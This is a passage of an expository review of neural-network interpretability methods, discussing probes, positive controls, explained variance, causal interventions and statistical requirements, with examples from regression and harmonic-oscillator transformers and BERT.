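Ravichander and colleagues also built a task in which the irrelevant property was pure noise. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random later position. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Task accuracy stayed the same for hidden states of length 10 to 600, but probes detected the c less well in the smaller networks.

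This last result affects how to interpret the regression models. Kantamneni and colleagues found that larger transformers encode w better, as one would expect if they were better at running the slope method. But larger networks also retain more information they don't need, so this trend is not evidence that they use w. The experiments showing this retention used bag-of-words and recurrent networks, which combine a whole sentence into one vector and may keep irrelevant details more readily than transformers do. Akyürek and colleagues' probes did worse on their fixed-weight control model, which fits that possibility.

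### A probe for routes not taken

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives a fuller example of how a probing experiment can go wrong. The experiment was meant to test whether Gemma-4-31B-it represents the route it is about to reject. Each prompt described a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, separate routes from each move, and rewards at the ends. The model answered with A or B. Sion planned to probe the hidden state just before the answer for a graph state on the unchosen route.

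The first target was the final state of that route. Before measuring any hidden states, Sion found that in all 300 pilot prompts this state had the lowest printed reward, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest number. Sion replaced the target with the state two steps along the unchosen route, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. The probe got credit for a pair of related prompts only if it was right on both, so guessing would score 1/36, or about 0.028.

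On 293 pairs held out for a single test, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline scored 0.195 using only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's own choice of A or B, without using hidden states or tracing paths through the graph. A probe that scored 0.15 would have looked like a positive result if compared only with chance, despite scoring below this baseline.

The failure did not show that Gemma lacks a representation of the other route. The probe matched the hidden state against fixed vectors for the candidate states' names, and this method could not identify even the states printed in the prompt. Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with those the model produced while reading each name in context, and the score rose to 0.688 on development data. But only two states lay two steps along, one on each route, and a control that found the state on the chosen route and picked the other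 scored 0.818. The 0.688 could therefore come entirely from information about the chosen route.

A better probe could not solve this problem, so Sion redesigned the prompts. The unchosen route now forked into a branch leading to a reward and one leading to a dead end. Swapping the two branches produced a matching prompt with the same chosen route and the same names. The candidate vectors were also bitwise identical, because the model had read the names before reaching the lines that differed. A predictor that knew only the choice and those vectors had to give the same answer for both prompts, so it could be right at most half the time.

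Before interpreting any result, Sion required the probe to find information that was certainly present. The probe identified the first state on the chosen route among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, above the 80% threshold set in advance, and found the continuation of the chosen route 75.6% of the time. For the unchosen route, it was right 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). Without the positive controls, the result for the unchosen route would have been as ambiguous as the first result.

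Sion also had to correct the definition of chance. In the redesigned task, a probe that guesses each answer at random gets both members of a pair right about a quarter of the time. But the correct answer always differs between the two members, so a probe with no information will get about half of the pairs right if its guesses also always differ. In a simulation of such a probe, the original test gave a false positive every time.

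Negative results from the regression probes raise the same question. When a Taylor probe finds no w in a small transformer, the network may not compute w, or it may store w in a form the probe cannot read, such as its product with the next x. A positive control would be to train or build a small network that is known to use the slope method and check whether the probe finds w in it.

### How powerful a probe should be

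Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting probes. They define probing as estimating how much information a representation holds about a property. A probe's errors can only make this amount look smaller, so any probe gives a lower bound and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property. Instead of a control task, they use a control function, which reduces the representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word, and they measure how much information the full representation adds. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's vectors added at most 12%.

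This argument is correct if the aim is to measure information. But a test of the network's method must determine which quantities the network has computed, and a flexible probe can do the computing itself.

A linear probe can be too weak, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a case where a network stores two nonnegative features, each usually zero, as a single number, the first minus the second. A positive number then nearly always means that the first feature is present, and a negative one that the second is. A decoder that can set negative values to zero, as many neurons do, recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder has an R² of only 1/2 for each. The next MLP could easily separate the two features, so a researcher with only a linear probe would underestimate what the network can use.

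One alternative keeps the strong probe and changes the score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to send the probe or the examples that train it. A pattern that is easy to extract needs few bits, while random labels need many, even if a large probe can eventually memorise them. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a comparison from that work in which a probe scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, with description lengths of 85 and 470 kilobits. The accuracies were close, but the description lengths differed more than fivefold, and the researchers did not have to tune the probe's size.

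*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the choice as a version of a familiar statistical problem. If the allowed explanations are too simple, none fits the network, and if they are too flexible, many incompatible ones fit equally well. The same trade-off applies to choosing how freely an alignment map may transform a hidden state.

In a test of which method a network uses, the most defensible limit on a probe is still what the next layer could read out itself. That favours linear probes, and the Taylor probe keeps their restriction while allowing for functions of w. A small MLP probe is also fair if it is about the size of the network's own MLP and the same probe fails on an untrained network and on the raw inputs. Even then, a successful probe supports only a modest claim. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the hidden state to an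 explanation of the network's computation, and place a successful probe near the bottom.

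## Does the encoding track performance, and how much of the hidden state does it explain?

A probe can find w in a network's hidden states even if the network never uses w. The performance and explained-variance criteria are meant to provide more evidence from the same recorded states, without editing the network. Under the performance criterion, a network that uses w should answer better where it encodes w better. Researchers can check this across models, across series lengths within one model, or across one model's training steps.

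### Across models

Kantamneni and colleagues found that, among their 25 regression models, those with smaller errors generally encoded w better, with one outlier. But each model had a different combination of depth and hidden-state length, and size probably affects both a model's error and how well it encodes w.

Differences in network size can make an encoding track performance even when the encoding is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a researcher trains four small and four large networks on y = wx and probes them for the largest x so far, which has no bearing on the answer. The small networks' predictions have an R² of 0.55 or 0.65 and their probes have an R² of 0.3 or 0.4, with each combination occurring once. The large networks' predictions score 0.85 or 0.95 and their probes score 0.7 or 0.8, again with each combination occurring once. The correlation between the two scores is 0.92 across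 all eight networks but exactly 0 within each size group, so it comes entirely from size and isn't evidence that the networks use the largest x. This could easily happen in practice, since Ravichander and colleagues found that larger networks retained more of a letter that was irrelevant to their task.

The remedy is to train several networks of each size from different random starting weights and compare only networks of the same size. It also helps to probe for an intermediate that the proposed method does not need. If that intermediate tracks performance just as well, the correlation is weak evidence that the networks use the method. For the harmonic oscillator, the intermediates of all three candidate methods tracked performance, although Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the transformers use only one.

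Comparing tasks within one model also holds size fixed. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B a few worked examples of an unnamed task, such as finding the first noun in a sentence or applying the logical operation AND to two binary numbers. They recorded the hidden state just before the answer and guessed the task from the ten most similar hidden states in their sample. A task's decodability is the share of these guesses that were correct. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, and the pattern held in four other models. But the researchers suggest that the model may encode some tasks better because they are more common in its training text. Such tasks may also be easier to carry out, so frequency could raise both decodability and accuracy, as size could when comparing different models.

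Han and colleagues then changed the model or its prompt and measured both quantities again:

| Change | Word-class tasks: decodability | Word-class tasks: accuracy | Bitwise tasks: decodability | Bitwise tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Further training of the first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
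| A more informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the last ten layers could not change decodability, because the researchers measured it at an earlier layer. Accuracy on the bitwise tasks still rose by 40 points, presumably because the model became better at using the encoding it already had. The new prompt made the word-class tasks almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only nine points. In both cases, later steps probably limited accuracy, which is the exception to the performance criterion noted earlier.

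According to Truong's summary, a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's hidden states and measured how much its task performance fell. They concluded that how well a probe decodes a property does not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

### Across lengths of series

Kantamneni and colleagues also chose five of the 25 models, evenly spaced in performance, and compared each model's prediction error with the probe's error for w (1 − R²) as the number of earlier pairs increased. In the best models, the two errors fell closely together. The researchers think the improving encoding of w explains in-context learning.

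This comparison holds size fixed, but the length of the series can also affect both measurements. As calculated earlier, the average of the products x·y predicts w better as the series grows. A network that multiplied this average by a constant would therefore show both trends without dividing y by x. A network that divided exactly would have w after one pair and show neither trend.

A sharper test would compare series of the same length. Suppose the true w is 0.5 and the probe reads 0.45 after five pairs. If the network multiplies its stored w by the next x, say 0.2, its output should be about 0.09 instead of 0.10. A researcher could check whether, over thousands of series, the output errors match the errors predicted from the probe in size and direction. Some of the mismatch would come from the probe itself, and a match would still be correlational, but series length could not explain it.

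### Across training steps

Researchers can also compare checkpoints, copies of one network saved at different points in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this with small transformers that learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but they solved the other pairs only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

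The fully trained network analysed in most detail treats numbers as angles. For inputs a and b, its intermediates are the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113 for five values of k, the key frequencies. It then scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies. If a = 100 and b = 20, the answer c = 7 makes every angle a whole number of turns, so all five cosines equal 1. For other answers the cosines are smaller or partly cancel, so c = 7 gets the highest score.

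Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before performance jumps. Restricted loss is the network's error when the researchers keep only the part of its output scores that comes from the sum a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when they remove only the key frequencies.

For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually switched from memorising to the trigonometric algorithm. The restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised solution.

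This is better evidence than a correlation across models because the network's size is constant and the measures are specific to one algorithm. It also reveals a problem with the performance criterion. For 8,000 epochs the network relied increasingly on the algorithm while test performance barely changed, so a researcher checking whether the two improved together during that period would have found that they did not.

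But Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after working out the finished network's algorithm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, researchers still typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures can show when a known algorithm formed but are little help in discovering which algorithm a network uses. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that their measures were specific to small networks on one task and could not predict when the jump would come.

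The measures do not give this early warning on every task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted them to networks that judge whether two whole numbers have the same parity. They selected runs with at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training data and generalising. In the four runs where they tried the measures, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

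Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. In one run, from around epoch 5,000, when test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases made the network generalise earlier and larger decreases made it generalise later. The training process had therefore already changed in a way that the progress measures did not detect.

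Evidence from larger language models is mixed. Han and colleagues found that task decodability and accuracy rose together, gradually, over the training of OLMo-7B. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, a probe for the target variable already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at step 1,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint tested. The models' own output scores took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 during training, an improvement the probe's score could not track because it was already near its maximum. The probe may have scored so high because the variable was easy to read from the prompt's wording, which a text-only predictor could check. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

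Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, repeated their interventions at successive training checkpoints, which gives causal evidence about each stage of training. Their transformer read 17-line programs with assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, then gave the value of one variable. Accuracy jumped from 12% to 56% when the network learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, and later rose above 99% when it learned to follow the chain of assignments.

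The researchers patched in activations from a program whose chain started with a different number. The results showed that the chain-following mechanism formed gradually and that the first-line shortcut never went away. On programs with the answer on line 1, patching where the shortcut operates changed the model's answer to the new number over 80% of the time throughout training. Overall accuracy therefore reflects both methods. The encoding of the chain's intermediate values should track accuracy mainly on programs where the shortcut fails, so a researcher should test those programs separately.

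### The reverse probe

An ordinary probe can recover w perfectly even if w accounts for a tiny part of the hidden state. To check that w is not in "some insignificant part" of the network, Kantamneni and colleagues predict the hidden state from w and w². If hᵢ is the hidden state for series i, the reverse probe's prediction is

ĥᵢ = a + b·wᵢ + c·wᵢ²

where a, b and c are vectors of the same length as the hidden state, fitted by least squares. Its score is

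R² = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state and ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. The w² term allows for models that store w quadratically. Kantamneni and colleagues averaged the score over lengths of series and took the highest value at any depth. They found that w often explained a large share of the variance, and concluded that these hidden states were dedicated to representing w.

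The reverse probe's score depends on the scale at which a network stores each quantity. In the earlier example of a hidden state that holds only w and the next x, with equal variance, the score is 0.5. If the network stores 3x instead of x, and the next layer's weights on that number are a third as large, the output is the same. But the variance of 3x is nine times that of x, so the score falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the network stores x/3, the score rises to 0.9. An ordinary linear probe would recover w perfectly in all three cases.

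### How variance and use come apart

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use essentially the same measure and call such analyses correlational. They trained small MLPs on 32 binary inputs to output both the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new inputs. Both answers play the same role in the last hidden layer, because the network reads each one out with one linear step. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy answer, the single input's value, explained over 50% of that layer's variance, while the hard one, whether the sum was odd, explained about 5%.

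The networks used both encodings. Editing the hidden state along one answer's direction flipped that answer without changing the other, unless the edit was extremely large. The hard answer needed much smaller edits than the other. A test that required an intermediate to explain almost all the variance would have rejected both, including the parity of four inputs, which the network computed perfectly.

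The gap in variance shares narrowed when the networks learned the hard answer first. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers trained on strings of brackets, the variance a feature explained did not correlate strongly with accuracy on that feature across training runs. The explained-variance and performance criteria can therefore give different results.

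A language model's hidden state holds so much information that no single intermediate variable is likely to account for most of it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The paper splits the hidden state at the last position into many features and identifies fifteen that seem to carry information about the names. Those fifteen together explain 30.7% of the variance, while the full set explains 99.7%. The remaining variance may also relate to the task in ways that the fifteen features don't capture.

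High-variance directions can also be irrelevant to the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance, and *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports that many of those it finds in a network's final layer are irrelevant to the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) finds that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the highest-variance directions are 96% different from those that a second method identifies as important. That study used a single text dataset and mostly 16 samples, so the exact figure may not generalise.

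An unused quantity can also score well if it correlates with a used one. Because w³ rises with w, a reverse probe from w³ alone would score well on a hidden state that holds only w, even if the network never computes w³. Similarly, when Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states for the oscillator from one method's intermediate, the intermediates of the other two methods still explained much of the variance.

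### Is high explained variance causal evidence?

The "weak causal" label depends on the assumption that a network would not dedicate part of itself to a quantity it never uses. This assumption has some support. A hidden state that consists almost entirely of w has to come from some nonlinear computation, and most of the regression models were so small that an unused quantity would have taken up space they needed for something else.

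Training rewards a network only for its outputs and does not directly penalise it for encoding quantities it does not use. Weight decay can eventually remove them, as it removed the memorised solution in modular addition, but that took thousands of epochs, and Kantamneni and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings. A quantity can also be present before any training. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe read the easy answer from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

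High explained variance is therefore better evidence than a high probe score, because it rules out w being only a small part of the hidden state. The result would be more convincing, though still correlational, if w explained much less variance in untrained networks of the same shape and rival intermediates explained much less in the trained ones. Low explained variance is weak evidence against the method, since the next layer can amplify a small signal.

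## Does changing the intermediate change the output as predicted?

A reverse probe predicts a hidden state from w, so a researcher can also ask it for the hidden state that would go with a different w. Kantamneni and colleagues based their intervention test on this. Take a series with x₁ = 0.5 and y₁ = 0.15, so that w = 0.3, and let the next x be 0.2. The right answer is 0.06. The researcher picks a new value, w′ = 0.5, and enters it in the fitted reverse probe:

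ĥ′ = a + b·w′ + c·w′² = a + 0.5b + 0.25c

The researcher then runs the network on the series, replaces the hidden state at one depth with ĥ′, and runs the remaining layers. If those layers multiply w by x, the output should be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing the output by x gives the implied weight, ŵ = ŷ/x, which should have moved from 0.3 to 0.5. The implied weight can be compared across series with different xs, but it is unreliable when x is small. An output error of 0.005 shifts ŵ by 0.025 if x is 0.2 and by 0.5 if x is 0.01.

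This test can distinguish a w that the network uses from one that a probe can only decode. Suppose a network uses the ratio method and answers 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. One entry of its hidden state also holds w, but no later layer reads that entry. A linear probe finds w perfectly, yet overwriting the entry with 0.5 leaves the output at 0.06 and ŵ at 0.3. In a network that uses the slope method, the same change gives an output of 0.10.

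Another ratio network might hold only x₁ and y₁, from which a flexible probe can still calculate w. Each of these numbers averages 0 for every value of w, so the reverse probe assigns the same hidden state to every w′, and inserting that state cannot make the output change with w′.

### The result in 25 networks

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set w′ = 0.5 for every series in all 25 of their regression models. The edit worked in four models, partly worked in five (three with a linear encoding and two with a quadratic one), and failed in 16.

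In the two quadratic cases, the implied weights included both 0.5 and −0.5. An edit to w² should produce both values, because both have the square 0.25. If the network takes the sign from the earlier pairs, ŵ should be −0.5 for the series whose true w is negative and 0.5 for the others. That would be a fully successful edit of w², which is a different intermediate from w.

Matching one target value is weak evidence that the output changes as predicted. Suppose a network responds to the edit at half strength, so its implied weight ŵ is 0.25 + 0.5w′, where w′ is the target. Then ŵ matches w′ at 0.5, but is 0.10 when w′ is −0.3. A researcher can catch this by trying values of w′ from −0.75 to 0.75 and checking that ŵ matches w′ throughout.

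### What a failed edit can mean

Some, though not necessarily all, of the 16 models that failed probably use another method, since the smaller models often had no detectable encoding of w for an edit to change.

But the edit can also fail in a network that uses w. Suppose the hidden state holds two numbers, w = 0.3 and the next x = 0.2, which the next layer multiplies. The reverse probe predicts the hidden state from w alone, so it sets the second number to the average x, which is 0. Replacing the state with its prediction for w′ = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0), and the network outputs 0. Adding only the predicted change, b(w′ − w) + c(w′² − w²), to the existing state gives (0.5, 0.2) and the correct output, 0.10.

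The network may also hold several copies of w, such as separate estimates from the earlier pairs. If the final answer depends on the average of ten estimates and the researcher changes one of them from 0.3 to 0.5, the average moves only to 0.32. Editing the estimates at all positions together, or editing at a later layer where the network has combined them, avoids this problem.

Nobody knew beforehand which of the 25 models used w, so we can't tell from the counts how often the test misses a network that uses it. The positive control suggested for the probes, a network known to use the slope method, would help here too.

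### Removing a property or replacing it

Some researchers delete a quantity from the hidden states instead of changing its value, then measure how much worse the network performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what was left. In the main setting, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before the removal.

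Removing almost anything from a hidden state can do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's word prediction accuracy fell to 62% when they removed coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) and to 90% when they removed random directions, which suggests that BERT uses this property. Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. This study found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but with only six properties it could have detected only a very strong one.

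The random control is only useful if the removal is precise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, the iterative method removed 779 directions, some of them overlapping, from hidden states of length 768. Mean projection, which compares the average hidden state of each class with the average of all the others, removed only 41. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each kind of removal.

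| Property removed | Iterative method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Fine parts of speech | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

For the first two properties, removing the directions found by the iterative method did less damage than removing random ones, so this method gives no evidence that BERT uses these properties, though mean projection does. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the removal method. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points with the iterative method, 15 with mean projection, and 7 with LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property.

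Replacing w tests a more specific prediction than removing it. If the network uses the slope method, removing w should make its answers worse, but so would an edit that broke some unrelated part of the network. Changing w from 0.3 to 0.5 should produce an output of 0.10 when x is 0.2. Accidental damage is unlikely to produce outputs of 0.5x on thousands of series.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of edit directly. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". Each edit was meant to change the grammatical number of the subject (singular "boy") and leave the number of the other noun (plural "keys") unchanged. The paper used separately trained probes to score each edit from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully it changed the subject's number) and selectivity (how well it preserved the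 other noun's number).

In BERT's last layer, two of the methods used the same classifiers, one to delete the subject's grammatical number and the other to replace it with the opposite value. Deletion scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while replacement scored 1.00 and 0.72. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, was 0.46 for deletion and 0.83 for replacement. Replacement was also more reliable in the earlier layers, although the best replacements there were nonlinear.

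Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural hidden state for the edit to match. This may also make the comparison unfair, because the scoring probes were trained on natural hidden states and may misjudge a state unlike any of them.

Deletion and replacement differ less when the intermediate is a number such as w. Deleting w usually means setting it to its average, which is 0 in these series. Because 0 is a valid weight, this is the same as replacing w with w′ = 0, and the slope method predicts an output of 0 for every x. A researcher who records only that accuracy fell has not tested that prediction.

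Removal is still useful for testing whether the network needs a particular copy of a quantity, but the result may mislead if later layers rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers apparently recovered the property from what remained. When they removed it from a later layer instead, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points.

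### Hidden states the network never produces

An edit can also create a hidden state that the network would never reach on its own. Suppose a network stores the sign of the next x as +1 or −1. The reverse probe averages over series, so it inserts 0. The later layers never received a 0 there during training, so their response may reveal little about how they normally use w.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that editing individual coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural distribution, unless that distribution is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In their simplest case, the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and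 so outside the disc. They also measured three common kinds of edit in real models, and all three moved hidden states away from the natural distribution.

An edit that moves activations outside their natural distribution is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction of the change. But Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which an edit gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The circuit adds three units to get a score, and a positive score means that the input belongs to class A. Natural inputs in class A always activate the first or second unit. The third unit is inactive on every natural input in class A or B.

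Adding the average difference between A and B to a class-B hidden state raised the score from 0 to 0.5, so the edit appeared to turn a B into an A. But the first two units stayed inactive, and the whole score came from the third. Someone who looked only at the output would have wrongly concluded that the edit used the network's normal way of recognising A.

The same circuit can also make an edit fail when it should succeed. It has two natural class-A states, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores 0, which is not class A. A reverse probe inserts such averages, so some failed edits of w may come from the averaging.

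One check for this problem, in the software library *reward-lens* (2026), measures how far each edited activation lies from the natural ones in standard deviations, allowing for correlations (the Mahalanobis distance), and flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged edit as harmful if it also has a large effect on the output. Both steps are doubtful. If natural activations have ten entries and a normal distribution, about 95% of them exceed a distance of 2, so the threshold needs to rise with the number of entries. A successful edit to a quantity the network uses should also have a large effect on the output.

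*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a better control. It patched hidden states in the language model Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions, disturbing them by about the same amount at each. Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and patching the second recovered none. General disruption would probably have affected both. The edited states also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but this is less useful evidence because most pairs of natural states already had a similarity of 0.997 or more.

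Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the distance measures. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an edit pushed the network into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

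Distance from the natural states did not identify those edits. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance. The edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were typically closer to the natural states than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

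Their own test restricts each neuron in the later layers, after the edit, to the range it takes on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. For planted pathways that drove individual neurons out of their normal range, the test's AUROC was at least 0.82 in every model. In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended on out-of-range neurons.

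This result is reassuring only about edits that push some neuron outside its range on natural inputs. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the edits that had worked through a planted pathway. The failure in Grant and colleagues' circuit is detectable because the circuit's third unit is always silent on natural inputs. The regression models have hidden states of at most 32 numbers, so it would be easy to record every neuron's range and look for edits that go outside it.

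### How many edits a claim needs

Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits to w and the output changes as predicted in 93 of them. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such a result as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and edits that the claim is about. To know that average to within ±ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to make

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

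randomly chosen edits, where the score for each edit lies between 0 and 1. For 95% confidence, that means 738 edits for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point.

The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every hundred edits and stops when it looks good will overstate the result. Asiaee's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version needs many edits, but a second version, which gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little, needs far fewer. In GPT-2 Small, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 attention heads from a clean prompt into the run on a corrupted one, which recovered about 97% of the normal behaviour on average. Establishing that average recovery was at least 90% took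 1,875 prompts with the simplest version and 102 with the second.

Searching for the best place to edit also requires more evidence, since the best result may be partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who tests them all and reports the best needs 1,732 edits per head instead of 738 for a margin of 5 points. The same correction applies to a regression model if the researcher tries the edit at every depth and reports the depth where it worked.

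The choice of edits matters at least as much as their number. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified copy that kept half of the units in one layer, and swapped unit values between images in both. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Similarly, changing w from 0.30 to 0.35 may work in a network where changing it to −0.70 fails, so a success rate for edits to w should be reported with the range of w′ tested.

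Testing more edits on one network also doesn't show whether other networks learned the same method. Kantamneni and colleagues had 5,000 series, enough to measure a success rate in one model to within about 2 percentage points. But they trained only one model of each size, and a second might have learned a different method.

### What a successful edit supports

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Researchers commonly described an activation patching result as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour, for example. The count relies on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so it probably includes many papers whose results were correct but carelessly worded.

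Kantamneni and colleagues treat the four successful regression models as strong causal evidence for the use of w, but this evidence has a similar gap. The edits show that the inserted hidden state is sufficient to set the implied weight to 0.5, but not that the network needs this hidden state, because another route might produce the same answer without the edit. Removing w at the same depth and looking for w at other depths and positions would each help test whether the network needs it.

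According to Joshi and colleagues, to claim that a component is necessary is to claim that the output for a particular input would have been different without it. Testing this requires assumptions about what stays fixed. In medicine this is very hard, since nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. It is easier in a neural network, which Asiaee notes is deterministic once the input and the edit are fixed, so a researcher can run the same series with and without the edit. Making sure that the edit changes only w is harder. Harding's control, which probes for other properties before and after the edit, can help check this.

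## The harmonic oscillator: three candidate methods put to all four tests

The harmonic oscillator is the standard physics model of anything that swings back and forth, such as a weight on a spring. Its equation is

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where x is the distance from the resting position, each dot means a rate of change over time, ω₀ sets how fast the weight oscillates, and γ sets how strongly friction slows it. Writing v for the velocity ẋ turns the equation into a rule for the pair s = (x, v), called the state. The rate of change of s is A·s, where A is a 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ).

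Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers, of the same sizes as their regression models, to predict an oscillator's next state from its earlier ones. Their main experiment had no friction (γ = 0) and used 5,000 series of 65 states. Each series had its own ω₀ between π/4 and 5π/4, its own starting position and velocity, and its own time step Δt between zero and one full period, 2π/ω₀. The networks received only the states, so they had to infer the effect of ω₀ and Δt from the earlier part of each series. The trained models predicted accurately even for values of ω₀ outside the training range, and their predictions improved as a series went on.

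### Three ways to take one step

The researchers listed three methods a transformer might use. Each has a 2×2 matrix as its intermediate, where regression had the single number w.

| Method | Next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of several states s and of AΔt·s for those states, with weights fixed in advance | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt·s + (AΔt)²s/2 + (AΔt)³s/6 + …, up to a chosen order | (AΔt)ʲ, tested at j = 3 |
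| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·s | e^(AΔt) |

Since A·s is the rate of change, AΔt·s would be the change over one step if that rate stayed constant. Linear multistep methods extrapolate from the rates at several points in time. The Taylor expansion uses only the latest state and corrects for how the rate changes. Summing its infinitely many terms gives the matrix exponential, which is exact for any step length.

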